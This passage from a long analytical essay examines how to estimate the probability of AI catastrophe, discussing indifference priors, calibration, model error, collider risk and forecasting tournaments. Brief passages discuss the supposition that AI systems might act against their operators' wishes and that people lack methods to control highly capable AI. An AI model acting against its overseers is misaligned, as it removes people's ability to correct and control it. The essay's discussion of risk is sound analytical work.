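But the passenger would want to know how bad the fire was. If staying at the airport carried a 2% chance of death and taking the plane carried a 20% chance, the fire would be no reason to board. Cowen's decision similarly depends on how much danger AI adds and how much it removes, so he can't leave both unestimated. Mowshowitz adds that the passenger may also be able to delay the flight and work on the plane, but Cowen thinks other countries, especially China, would not wait.

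Cowen also predicts in his essay that, in the long term, the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. If nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology, nobody can foresee that either. He could base the prediction on how well earlier technologies have turned out, but then he would be relying on a base rate after all, and would need to justify it.

### Does total ignorance mean 50%?

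Alexander has a rule of his own for these situations. If someone is totally uncertain about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", he should give it a probability of 50%. Anyone who gives a different number must have some further reason and should say what it is. (Alexander didn't get his 33% from this rule. He says it came from thinking about the question a lot.)

The rule can't be right for every statement. Someone who knows nothing about the starship would have to give a 50% probability to each of three statements: that the aliens are scientists, that they are missionaries and that they are traders. These probabilities add up to 150%, but if the aliens can only be one of the three, the total can't be more than 100%.

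The rule is a special case of the principle of indifference. According to this principle, a person who has no reason to favour any of several possibilities should give them equal probabilities, provided that exactly one of them must be true. With two possibilities each gets one half, and with six each gets one sixth. The principle works well for dice, because the faces of a die are alike in every way that affects the roll, which is a good reason to count six faces and not some other set of outcomes. For AI there is no such natural way to divide the possibilities, and the answer depends on the division:

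| How a person divides the possibilities | Chance of AI catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe, or no catastrophe | 1 in 2 |
| Catastrophe, a damaged but surviving civilisation, or a good outcome | 1 in 3 |
| Superintelligence arrives or doesn't; if it does, catastrophe follows or doesn't | 1 in 4 |
| Each of the three steps in the chain happens or doesn't, given the one before | 1 in 8 |

The problem remains even if everyone agrees on what they are estimating. Suppose we know only that a research problem will take between 10 and 100 years of steady work to solve. If every length of time in that range is equally likely, the chance of a solution within 20 years is 10 out of 90, or 11%. But the same facts can be stated as a speed, with researchers solving between 1% and 10% of the problem each year. They will finish within 20 years if the speed is above 5%. If every speed is equally likely,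 the chance of that is 5 out of 9, or 56%. The second estimate is five times the first, even though both are based on the same information.

Alexander objected to counting a hundred starship stories because they weren't equally likely. The same objection applies to a list of only two, in which the aliens either kill everyone or don't, and to Carey's remark that uncertainty should push an estimate towards 50%. Their point against Cowen holds only in a weaker form, that ignorance alone doesn't justify a low estimate because it doesn't justify any particular estimate.

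Mowshowitz uses indifference to reach the opposite conclusion from Cowen's. He says truly agnostic people should expect the future to go badly, because most possible arrangements of matter, and most possible minds, contain little that humans value. This assumes that developers in effect pick a mind at random. Car factories reliably make cars, even though most possible arrangements of steel and rubber aren't cars. Mowshowitz thinks AI developers are much worse than car makers at making what they intend to, and he may be right, but then his conclusion comes from a claim about what developers can do, not from agnosticism.

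Some people conclude that a person in this position shouldn't have an exact credence. *Should you go with your best guess*, which argues against precise credences, gives the example of a pause in AI development. A pause might give researchers time to make AI safe, but it might also come too early to help, or give less careful developers time to catch up. Someone weighing these possibilities has only a vague picture of the effects and may find any exact number arbitrary. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* replies that the evidence can best support a particular credence even when we don't know how to arrive at it. Neither view justifies going from ignorance to a credence of one in a million, since a number that small needs as much support as any other.

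### A missing method as evidence

People usually know something about a step. They may know, for instance, that nobody has yet found a way to take it. That fact is evidence, and its strength depends on the likelihood ratio.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose someone's prior that a step will happen within fifty years is 30%. She thinks that if it is going to happen, there is an 80% chance that nobody would know a method today, because fifty years is long enough to discover one. If it isn't going to happen, the chance is 98%. (It isn't 100% because people sometimes know how to do something and never do it, perhaps because of the cost or a ban.)

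Out of a thousand steps like this one, 300 would happen within fifty years, and 240 of those have no known method today. The other 700 would not happen in that time, and 686 of those have no known method. So of the 926 steps with no known method, 240 would happen, or about 26%. Learning that the method is missing has lowered her credence from 30% to 26%.

She then considers whether the step will happen within two years, for which her prior is 5%. If a step is going to happen that soon, somebody has usually worked out how to do it, so she puts the chance that such a step has no known method at only 10%. Out of ten thousand steps, 500 will happen within two years, and 50 of those have no known method. Of the other 9,500, 9,310 have no known method. So 50 of the 9,360 steps with no known method will happen within two years, or about 0.5%.

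| | Within fifty years | Within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of no known method today if the step will happen | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Chance of no known method today if it won't | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Credence after learning that there is no known method | 26% | 0.5% |

Not knowing how a step would happen is therefore strong evidence against it happening soon, but only weak evidence against it happening much later. If nobody knows how to build superintelligence, for example, that is a good reason to doubt it will arrive within two years, but little reason to doubt it will arrive within fifty.

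The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. If the 80% were only 50%, the fifty-year credence would fall to 18%, which is still substantial. For this evidence alone to lower her credence from 30% to one in a million, she would have to believe that, of the steps that happen within fifty years, only about two in a million are ones that nobody knew how to achieve at the start.

The priors in this calculation must not already account for the lack of a known method. Many people who put the chance of superintelligence within fifty years at 30% have already taken into account that nobody knows how to build it. If they then lower that estimate because the method is unknown, they count the same evidence twice.

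Engineers sometimes follow a procedure that works without understanding why it works. If they could reach advanced AI by training larger systems in familiar ways, they would have a method even though nobody could explain how the new abilities arise. A missing explanation is weaker evidence against an early arrival than a missing procedure, so the 10% in the two-year case would then be too low.

### When a failed search counts for more

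The doctors in Alexander's example had no evidence that the virus spread between people because nobody had looked for any. They would have had none whether or not it spread, so the likelihood ratio was 1 and their credence that it spread should not have changed. Suppose instead that they had run a study with a 95% chance of detecting any spread, and it had detected none. If such a study rarely gave false alarms, the ratio would have been about 0.05, which would lower a credence of 50% to about 5%.

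If a method is within reach and a competent group of researchers has a 20% chance of finding it each year, they have about an 11% chance of failing ten years in a row, so a decade of failure is fairly strong evidence that the method is out of reach. The evidence is much weaker if the researchers were all trying the same mistaken idea or all lacked the same tool, because one obstacle could then explain all ten failures. In the 1950s, people began trying to build machines that think like humans, with only a tiny fraction of today's computing power. Their failure showed that the problem was hard with the computers of the time, but it is poor evidence about what researchers can do with better ones.

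Not knowing of a method is also stronger evidence against a step if a method would have left visible traces. If the jeweller sees no footprints in the fresh snow around his shop, he can be fairly confident that no burglar has walked up to the door, even if he has never thought about how burglars work. A company about to release superintelligence would probably have impressive prototypes, and outsiders would probably hear about them unless the company kept them secret. But somebody who expects a breakthrough in thirty years wouldn't expect to see such prototypes now.

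*AI risks* (2023), a post on a pseudonymous blog, applies this reasoning to the step from superintelligence to catastrophe. The blogger observes that computers had become much better at chess, drawing and conversation without showing even as much will of their own as a seagull. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot talked as if it had desires and feelings, Microsoft stopped it. He argues that if cleverness alone gave machines dangerous desires, people should have seen some resistance by then.

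The argument has the right form, since it rests on something people would expect to see if the danger were real. Its strength depends on how early signs of danger would appear. A chatbot that can only answer messages has few ways to resist anyone, so its good behaviour would be unsurprising whether or not the danger is real. The blogger was writing in March 2023, and by his own reasoning he would have to raise his estimate if later systems began to act against their operators' wishes.

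Some steps may leave few traces until they are nearly complete, as self-amplification does in the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*.

Not knowing how to do something can also be a reason to doubt that AI will be safe. Mowshowitz says that people will need ways to keep highly capable AI under control and don't have them. If superintelligence were two years away, the lack of a method today would be strong evidence that nobody would have one in time, but if it were fifty years away, the evidence would be weak. So a critic may reject a two-year forecast because nobody knows how to build superintelligence, but can't also claim that if it did arrive in two years, somebody would surely have worked out how to control it. How dangerous it would be to lack a method depends on how much control people would need, which Grace says nobody has measured.

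## What would justify an estimate of one in a million?

Not knowing how a step would happen can't by itself justify an estimate as low as one in a million. The readers who wanted to enter that figure in the Global Priorities Project's calculator needed some other reason to be so sure, and Alexander wrote a long answer about how good that reason would have to be.

Alexander starts from calibration, which is how well a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated person who makes a hundred predictions with 90% confidence gets about ten wrong. If she puts the chance of superintelligence this century at one in a million, she should expect to get only one wrong in a million similar predictions, all about the next hundred years of science and technology. Alexander estimates that a page holds 25 predictions and that *War and Peace* has about 1,500 pages, so a million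 predictions would fill 27 books of that length.

He adds that experts have a poor record when they say a technology won't arrive. The astronomer Joseph de Lalande told the French Academy that nobody could build a hot-air balloon, and the Montgolfier brothers flew one less than a year later. A few famous mistakes don't give a base rate, since people forget the experts who correctly said that nobody would build a perpetual motion machine. But even a few mistakes undermine a claimed error rate of one in a million, unless experts have also made millions of correct predictions.

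Alexander also points out that a critic may have ruled out one route to AI and forgotten the others. If there is a 1% chance that genetic engineers will produce people far cleverer than anyone who has ever lived, and a 1% chance that those people would then build human-level AI within the century, this route alone has a probability of one in ten thousand, a hundred times the critic's estimate of one in a million. If there is a 10% chance that the hard part of brain design was complete by the time rats evolved, so that the rest is mostly a matter of scale, and a 10% chance that researchers will at least reach the level of a rat, the probability by that route is one in a hundred.

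Alexander chose these percentages for illustration, and a critic may think them too high. But to keep the genetic route below one in a million, she would have to cut the combined chance of its two steps more than a hundredfold, for example by putting each below 0.1%. She would also have to put every other route below one in a million, including those she hasn't thought of. Her estimate is easier to defend if it refers to catastrophe, because these routes lead only to human-level AI. She could then accept the one in a hundred and argue that such AI has less than a one in ten thousand chance of causing a catastrophe.

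Alexander compares the critic's estimate with those of a sample of the most-cited AI researchers. By his account, they gave human-level AI a 70% chance of arriving within a century. If it did arrive, they gave superintelligence a 50% chance and existential catastrophe a 10% chance. He multiplies all three and gets about 4%. But the 10% is conditional on human-level AI, not on superintelligence, so he should have left out the 50%, which gives 7%. Either figure is tens of thousands of times higher than the critic's.

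### How often people are wrong when they feel certain

Alexander's argument rests mostly on psychology experiments in which people answer trivia questions with two possible answers and then say how confident they are. According to his figures, people who said they were 99% sure were wrong about 20% of the time. Those who put their chance of error at 1 in 100,000 were wrong about 15% of the time, and those who put it at one in a million were wrong about 5% of the time, which is 50,000 times as often as they estimated.

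Research on such extreme confidence goes back to 1977, when the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran experiments on how often people are right when they feel virtually certain. In Alexander's numbers, people who said "one in a million" gave a chance of error ten thousand times smaller than people who said "one in a hundred", but their actual error rate was only four times smaller. So the more confident people did know more, but the extra zeros in their estimates added almost no information.

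General-knowledge questions seem to produce unusually high overconfidence, however. As *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* explains, David Ronis and Frank Yates found in 1987 that overconfidence depends on the type of question and on how researchers ask for the confidence rating. Weather forecasters, expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers, who regularly learn whether they were right, show little or no overconfidence. People are most overconfident on the hardest tasks and tend to be underconfident on very easy ones.

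Forecasting AI over a century is hard and nobody gets regular feedback on it, so forecasters are more likely to make errors like the trivia players' than to be as accurate as the weather forecasters. But the 5% error rate doesn't mean that AI catastrophe has a 5% chance whenever a critic calls it one in a million. The experimenters asked questions that people could easily get wrong, whereas someone who says she has less than a one in a million chance of winning tomorrow's lottery is not wrong 5% of the time.

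Alexander found a closer comparison in a survey of readers of Less Wrong, an online forum about reasoning. Of 1,400 respondents, about 80 were at least 99.9% certain that intelligent aliens live elsewhere in our galaxy, and about 170 were at least 99.9% certain that none do. One of these groups must be wrong. So at least 80 of these 250 people, or about a third, were wrong, even though they had put their chance of error at one in a thousand or less. They had nothing at stake and may have answered carelessly, but as with the future of AI, nobody could look up the answer.

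### When the argument itself may be wrong

A critic may have more than a feeling of certainty. She may have an argument, perhaps a detailed model, from which she calculates a risk of one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why she still shouldn't simply adopt that number. What she has calculated is the risk on the assumption that her argument is sound. To get the actual risk, she has to allow for the chance that it isn't:

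P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound. The first product is the risk from cases where the argument is sound, and the second is the risk from cases where it is not.

Suppose the critic's model gives a risk of one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong, in which case the risk is 2%. The possibility that the model is right contributes 0.000001 × 0.95, or slightly less than one in a million, to the total risk. The possibility that it is wrong contributes 0.02 × 0.05, or one in a thousand. The total is therefore about one in a thousand, almost all of it from the second contribution. Even if the model's estimate were a thousand times smaller, the total would barely change.

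The total depends heavily on the 2%, though. With the same model and the same 5% chance of error, other values for the risk if the model is wrong give very different results:

| Risk if the model is wrong | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 1 in 100 |
| 2% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 690,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

The formula therefore allows a very low estimate, but the critic has to defend more than her model. If she keeps the 2%, she must be at least 99.995% sure of her model to hold the second product to one in a million. If she admits a 5% chance of error, she must explain why the risk would be tiny even if her model is wrong. Her opponent must also justify the 2%. It stands for what a reasonable person would believe about AI catastrophe without the model, and ignorance alone isn't enough to justify it either.

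Alexander made much the same point in an earlier post, *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. The chance that the model contains a bug, or that someone typed the candidates' names in the wrong order, is far higher than one in a billion. Alexander argues that a person who discovers such an error goes back to what he believed before he saw the model, which in this example is 50%, even though the error could have made the model's estimate too low. Ord and colleagues add that when an argument gives an extremely low probability, there is hardly any room for it to be lower, so practically any correction will be upwards.

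### How often arguments fail

The critic also needs some idea of how likely her argument is to be wrong. Ord and colleagues first look at how often journals retract published papers. In a large database of biomedical research, journals had retracted only about 6 papers in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some retractions are for misconduct, but many flawed papers are never retracted because nobody notices the flaw or thinks it serious enough.

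Ord and colleagues then estimate the chance of a mistake in a simple calculation. Studies of hospital drug charts imply that staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. They settle on one in a thousand as a reasonable guess.

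None of these figures measures how often a risk assessment fails badly enough to change its conclusion. Many rounding errors make no difference, and a paper with perfect arithmetic can still rest on a bad assumption. Ord and colleagues therefore distinguish errors in calculation from errors in models and theories. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. Their model was wrong because it left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb, even though they understood the physics. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory was incomplete. Nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which heats the planet from inside.

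A model of AI risk seems more exposed to such failures than a bomb calculation, because it has no established theory comparable to physics behind it. A 5% chance of error therefore looks low for the critic's model. It looks equally low for a model that gives a 90% risk, though in that case allowing for error reduces the estimate. If that model has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the risk is 2% if it is wrong, the total risk is about 86%. This is a small change compared with the many-fold increase that the same allowance for error makes to a tiny estimate.

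### The collider case

Ord and colleagues apply their formula to particle colliders. Some people feared that colliders might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, or a clump of "strange matter" that converted everything it touched. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, and the Moon and stars have survived. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 at an Oxford conference.

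For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an earlier American machine, physicists calculated that the risk from strange matter was less than two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

The argument did turn out to contain a mistake. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. If such collisions often destroyed planets, only people on the surviving planets could consider the question. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original figure. This case supports both parts of the formula, because a careful argument by experts was flawed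 and the danger was still tiny after the correction.

The simple cosmic-ray argument had a gap of its own as applied to the Large Hadron Collider. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider might move slowly enough to stay. Alexander notes that someone who gives the argument a 99% chance of being sound can use it to cut their risk estimate by a factor of a hundred, but not 10^20.

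Mangano and Steven Giddings published a better analysis in 2008, with several arguments that back each other up. Established physics implies that small black holes evaporate at once. If they don't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and the ones that cosmic rays make would have stopped inside the Earth long ago without destroying it. If they neither evaporate nor keep their charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Giddings and Mangano gave no probability and concluded that there was "no risk of any significance".

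Ord and colleagues considered this a great improvement but still wanted to know how likely disaster would be if the whole analysis failed. For illustration, they supposed that society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the chance of disaster would have to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the analysis had only a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%, and they didn't think anyone had shown that it was.

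That demand may be too strict. Even if the safety analysis were flawed, a collider could destroy the Earth only through new and very specific physics, and a physicist might reasonably put the chance of that well below 0.15%. But the physicist would then be giving the separate argument that Ord and colleagues asked for.

Someone with a low estimate of AI risk could follow the same strategy. Suppose she has three arguments, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, and any one of them would bring the risk down to one in a million if it were sound. If they fail independently, all three fail together only about one time in 8,000. With a 2% risk in that case, the total is about 3.5 in a million. The difficulty is independence. If all three arguments assume that future AI will resemble today's, one surprise could defeat them all. (Multiplying together the failure rates of several practical safeguards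 raises the same difficulty.)

### Where tiny probabilities are sound

People correctly assign tiny probabilities all the time, and the philosopher David Thorstad stresses how common such probabilities are. Ord and colleagues themselves remark that nobody could run a lottery without predicting probabilities below one in a million. If Bob is one of a billion people in a lottery, his chance of winning is one in a billion, and Alexander sees no need to raise that estimate to allow for the possibility that he has misunderstood how lotteries work. Somebody may have rigged the draw, but they are no more likely to have rigged it for Bob than for anyone else. In the formula, Bob's chance is therefore about one in a billion whether or not the argument is sound.

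A long record can also justify an estimate of one in a million, but no record that long exists for advanced AI. Alexander asks whether he can give a one in a million chance that somebody disproves Pythagoras's theorem next year. He supposes that about 5,000 great theorems have received comparable scrutiny for an average of 200 years each, which adds up to a million years of scrutiny without a disproof. Such a record would also be unsurprising if the true rate were two in a million, but the estimate is close enough.

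Critics sometimes treat AI catastrophe like Bob's ticket, as one narrow outcome among a vast number. Alexander accepts this kind of reasoning about Hell, because a universe with a Hell needs separate mechanisms to judge people, transport the wicked and punish them, and most possible universes have none of these. But he also shows that the method can easily go wrong. About 150 million Americans were eligible to become president in 2016, but it would have been silly to conclude that Hillary Clinton's chance was one in 150 million. Her lead in the polls was a better guide than the number of possible candidates. To use the Hell argument against AI catastrophe, a critic would have to show that catastrophe requires a long list of unlikely details, and people such as Mowshowitz deny that it does.

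The blog post *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* offers a more general defence. Its author objects to the habit of giving every unprecedented disaster at least a 1% chance. He argues that in large systems, probabilities are often close to 0 or 1. The chance that 20 fair coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion. He says complicated systems often behave the same way, with an outcome almost certain on one side of a threshold and almost impossible on the other. He also thinks AI is on the safe side of its threshold, because every earlier scientific or industrial revolution ran into diminishing returns long before it produced anything like superintelligence.

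The coin example depends on knowing that the coins are fair. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the coins all have two heads, the chance of getting all heads is about one in a thousand, whether there are 20 coins or 40. Thresholds cause a similar problem. If disaster is nearly certain on one side of a threshold, a person who is 90% sure that AI development is on the safe side should put the risk at about 10%, even if the risk there is tiny.

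Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, had made a version of this reply. The post's author answers that historical patterns and mathematical models are backed by evidence, and that people who want to overturn them should produce contrary evidence or identify a definite flaw, not merely say that there might be one. This is fair up to a point. A critic with a lot of evidence can push P(not A) very low. But a few industrial revolutions are too few to push it anywhere near one in a million, even if they all support the same conclusion.

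If the mere possibility of error were enough to make something dangerous, people might have to give up almost everything. Ord and colleagues consider someone who worries that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Nobody can prove that it won't, but *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two worries cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a related objection, that a principle of paying attention to small chances of huge disasters would forbid nearly anything. It replies that the objection hardly applies to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. But someone who gives a very low estimate disputes those probabilities. The better answer to her is that people have proposed ways AI could cause harm, which critics and defenders can examine, while the worry about the pencil comes with no such proposals.

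Ord and colleagues admit that their own argument could be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a reported risk of one in a billion needs no correction, and a 10% chance that it should be raised to one in a million, as in one of their examples. The weighted average is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

### What sceptical forecasters say

Very low estimates are less common among sceptical forecasters than one might expect. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. According to Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, the participants included 89 superforecasters, people with a strong record on questions about the near future, and 80 experts. They made forecasts and exchanged arguments to try to persuade each other.

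The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Even the lower figure is 3,800 times one in a million, and it leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

Forecasts of AI extinction vary much more than the medians suggest. Excluding people who answered zero, the middle 90% of forecasts ran from slightly less than one in a million to 37%. Seven people answered zero, six of them superforecasters, according to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*. Together, these figures suggest that roughly one forecaster in ten put the risk at about one in a million or less. So some people with good forecasting records support the very low estimate, though most of their peers gave estimates at least a thousand times higher.

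There are reasons to distrust both groups. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts may have started out more worried than their colleagues elsewhere. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspects that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years, and success on those may not show that they can forecast 2100. Forecasters also can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, and *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* mentions people on Metaculus who joked about betting low for that reason. The institute tried to address this by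 paying for persuasive arguments and for accurate predictions of what other participants would say.

Few people changed their minds, despite the money. The organisers had hoped that experts and superforecasters would converge on good predictions, but in most categories they didn't, according to Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament*. Some participants blamed the format, with its dozens of questions and slow written exchanges. One of them thought the format couldn't handle a disagreement as basic as the one about AI. In 2024 the institute published a follow-up study of AI alone, in which it put more effort into finding out why sceptical and concerned forecasters disagree.

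Their record since then doesn't settle who is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. Newer surveys mostly show how much the answer depends on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential security gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They were leading figures in the movement to prevent such disasters, so a high estimate is unsurprising.

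The way researchers ask the question can matter even more. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, it asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X", after showing them examples such as the chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn becomes US president (1 in 10 million). The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, the latter 600,000 times smaller than the earlier median of 2%.

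The institute changed both the form of the answer and the examples, so nobody knows which change had the larger effect. People who answer in percentages may not think of anything below 1%, while people who have just read about lightning may look for something rarer than lightning. The graduates don't seem to have had a stable number in mind, so neither their 2% nor their 1 in 30 million is good evidence for or against a very low estimate. The calculator that offered nothing below 0.01% may have influenced its users in the same way.

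An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be weaker among tournament participants. Their reasons were that most of the experts already had considered views and that superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that a much weaker effect could still be huge. If the "1 in X" format lowered the superforecasters' median a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, both medians would be three or four in a million.

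## Can a probability be put on a step nobody knows how to take?

If a few examples and a different answer format can shrink people's estimates by a factor of 600,000, perhaps nobody should give estimates at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments, at least, should ignore such estimates. They imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Nobody would act on that number without asking where it came from, and they think people should ask the same about estimates of AI risk.

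Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind researchers or companies making such forecasts, and they largely agree that a unique event can in principle be given a probability. But they think a government that restricts what people may do, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, owes those people a reason they could accept, and that a forecaster's unsupported 10% isn't such a reason. They know of only three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability: from past cases, from a model, or from the forecaster's own judgment. They think all three fail for human extinction from AI.

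### Past cases, models and judgment

An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. A different choice of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, a difference the insurer can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but Philip Tetlock points out that a Greek exit could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have tried using extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these can be used to predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

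They admit that this is a difference of degree, since no reference class is ever clearly the correct one. This weakens their case a little. If past cases become gradually less informative as events become stranger, estimates should gradually lose precision too, and it isn't obvious when they become worthless.

A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Forecasters have no comparable model of AI. Some assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as the brain, then guess how much the brain performs. Even if they are right about both, they still can't tell from this whether people would keep control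 of the AI.

The remaining option is to rely on people's judgment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less, and a quarter gave numbers too close to zero to see on a chart of the results. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

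A forecaster who can't explain her estimate might point to her track record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a good record on elections wouldn't make her forecasts about aliens credible. They add that the usual scoring methods barely penalize overstating rare risks. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of everything they forecast, but one of them never gives an answer below 1%. Showing that this forecaster is the worse of the two would take around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and around a trillion under the Brier score, both common measures of accuracy.

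They conclude that nobody could detect such a habit, but this is too strong. In their example the two forecasters answer different questions, and only about one question in a hundred concerns an event rare enough for the habit to matter. Suppose a forecaster instead answers 300 unrelated questions about rare events and gives each event a 1% chance. If none of them happens, she should doubt her numbers, because that would happen only about 5% of the time if she were right. The same kind of test would take 30,000 questions for a claim of 1 in 10,000 and three million for a claim of one in a million. So a track record can give some support to an estimate of 1%, but hardly any to a very low estimate. (And in both cases, skill with other rare events may not carry over to AI.)

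In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal explains why the errors can be so large. Someone who doesn't know the population of Tanzania can still be sure that it is more than ten thousand and less than a few billion, which limits how wrong her guess can be. The probability of extinction has no such lower limit. In one survey of AI experts, estimates of the probability of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 billion.

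Even plenty of data may not yield a reliable probability. Researchers compiled records of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years and found a regular relationship between the number of deaths and how often attacks that deadly occur. titotal extended the pattern to the whole human population and got a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next fifty years. But the death tolls in the data span three orders of magnitude, and the calculation extends the pattern across seven more. If the trend line curves slightly downwards, the chance could be a thousand times smaller. titotal tells readers not to take the number very seriously.

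titotal also warns against trying to be modest. Ed knows nothing about supervolcanoes and thinks that 99% confidence would be arrogant, so he gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next fifty years. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or 700 times lower. Ed has made the mistake of letting ignorance push his estimate towards 50%. But his friends can correct him by looking up what geologists know about Yellowstone, whereas nobody can look up the chance of AI catastrophe. His example shows that a modest-sounding estimate can be far too high, not that the usual estimates of AI risk are.

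Most of these objections apply to low estimates as well as high ones, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't always apply them consistently. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%, they objected that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist. That implies an optimist's estimate should be no higher than roughly 0.015%. They also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk, and a commenter below the essay asks how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They could reply that a driver can know worn brakes make a crash more likely without knowing how likely a crash is, but they would need an equally clear reason to think that restrictions increase the risk.

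### Does refusing to give a number mean zero?

The philosopher Richard Chappell argues in *Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think (about trade-offs)* (2024) that people who won't put a number on something often treat it as if it didn't matter at all. He had donated to a project that tries to reduce the suffering of farmed shrimp, and was responding to the common objection that nobody can measure that suffering against other good causes. Chappell says that anyone who decides where to give is already comparing causes, and that refusing to count the shrimp in effect counts them as zero. He considers even a rough estimate better than that.

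Governments have the same problem when they divide money among pandemics, asteroids and AI. If officials assign probabilities to the first two but not to AI, they may spend nothing on AI risk even though nobody has argued that it is small.

But someone who refuses to give a probability can still believe it is above zero. A homeowner can buy a $30 smoke alarm without ever estimating the chance of a fire. If the alarm would save her $100,000 in a fire, it is worth the money only if the chance of a fire during the alarm's lifetime is above 0.03%. Her purchase implies that she believes the chance is above that threshold, but she doesn't have to know whether it is 1% or 5%.

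Chappell is therefore right that a choice commits people to something about the probability, but often only to its being above or below some threshold. A government that spends nothing on AI risk is acting as if the risk is too low to justify the cheapest useful precaution, and the threshold for that may be far above zero.

Forecasters who defend numbers also argue that words are worse. One person may call a risk negligible and mean one in a million, while another means 1%. If they give numbers, they can see how far apart they are and look for the reason. Suppose a cyberattack carried out with AI shuts down the American power grid for a day. Someone who had thought this almost impossible would have to revise her views a lot, while someone who had expected it would hardly change his. Asking both about such an attack beforehand would show part of their disagreement.

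Forecasts can also show how opinion changes as news comes in. On Metaculus, the forecasters' combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. During the same months, the press published confident articles saying that Russia wouldn't invade. This is a good argument for forecasting wars but a weaker one for forecasting AI extinction, because forecasters had many past invasions to learn from and the question about Ukraine was settled within weeks. Their numbers were valuable because they turned out to be informative, and nobody has been able to check whether forecasts of AI extinction are informative too.

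### A range in place of one number

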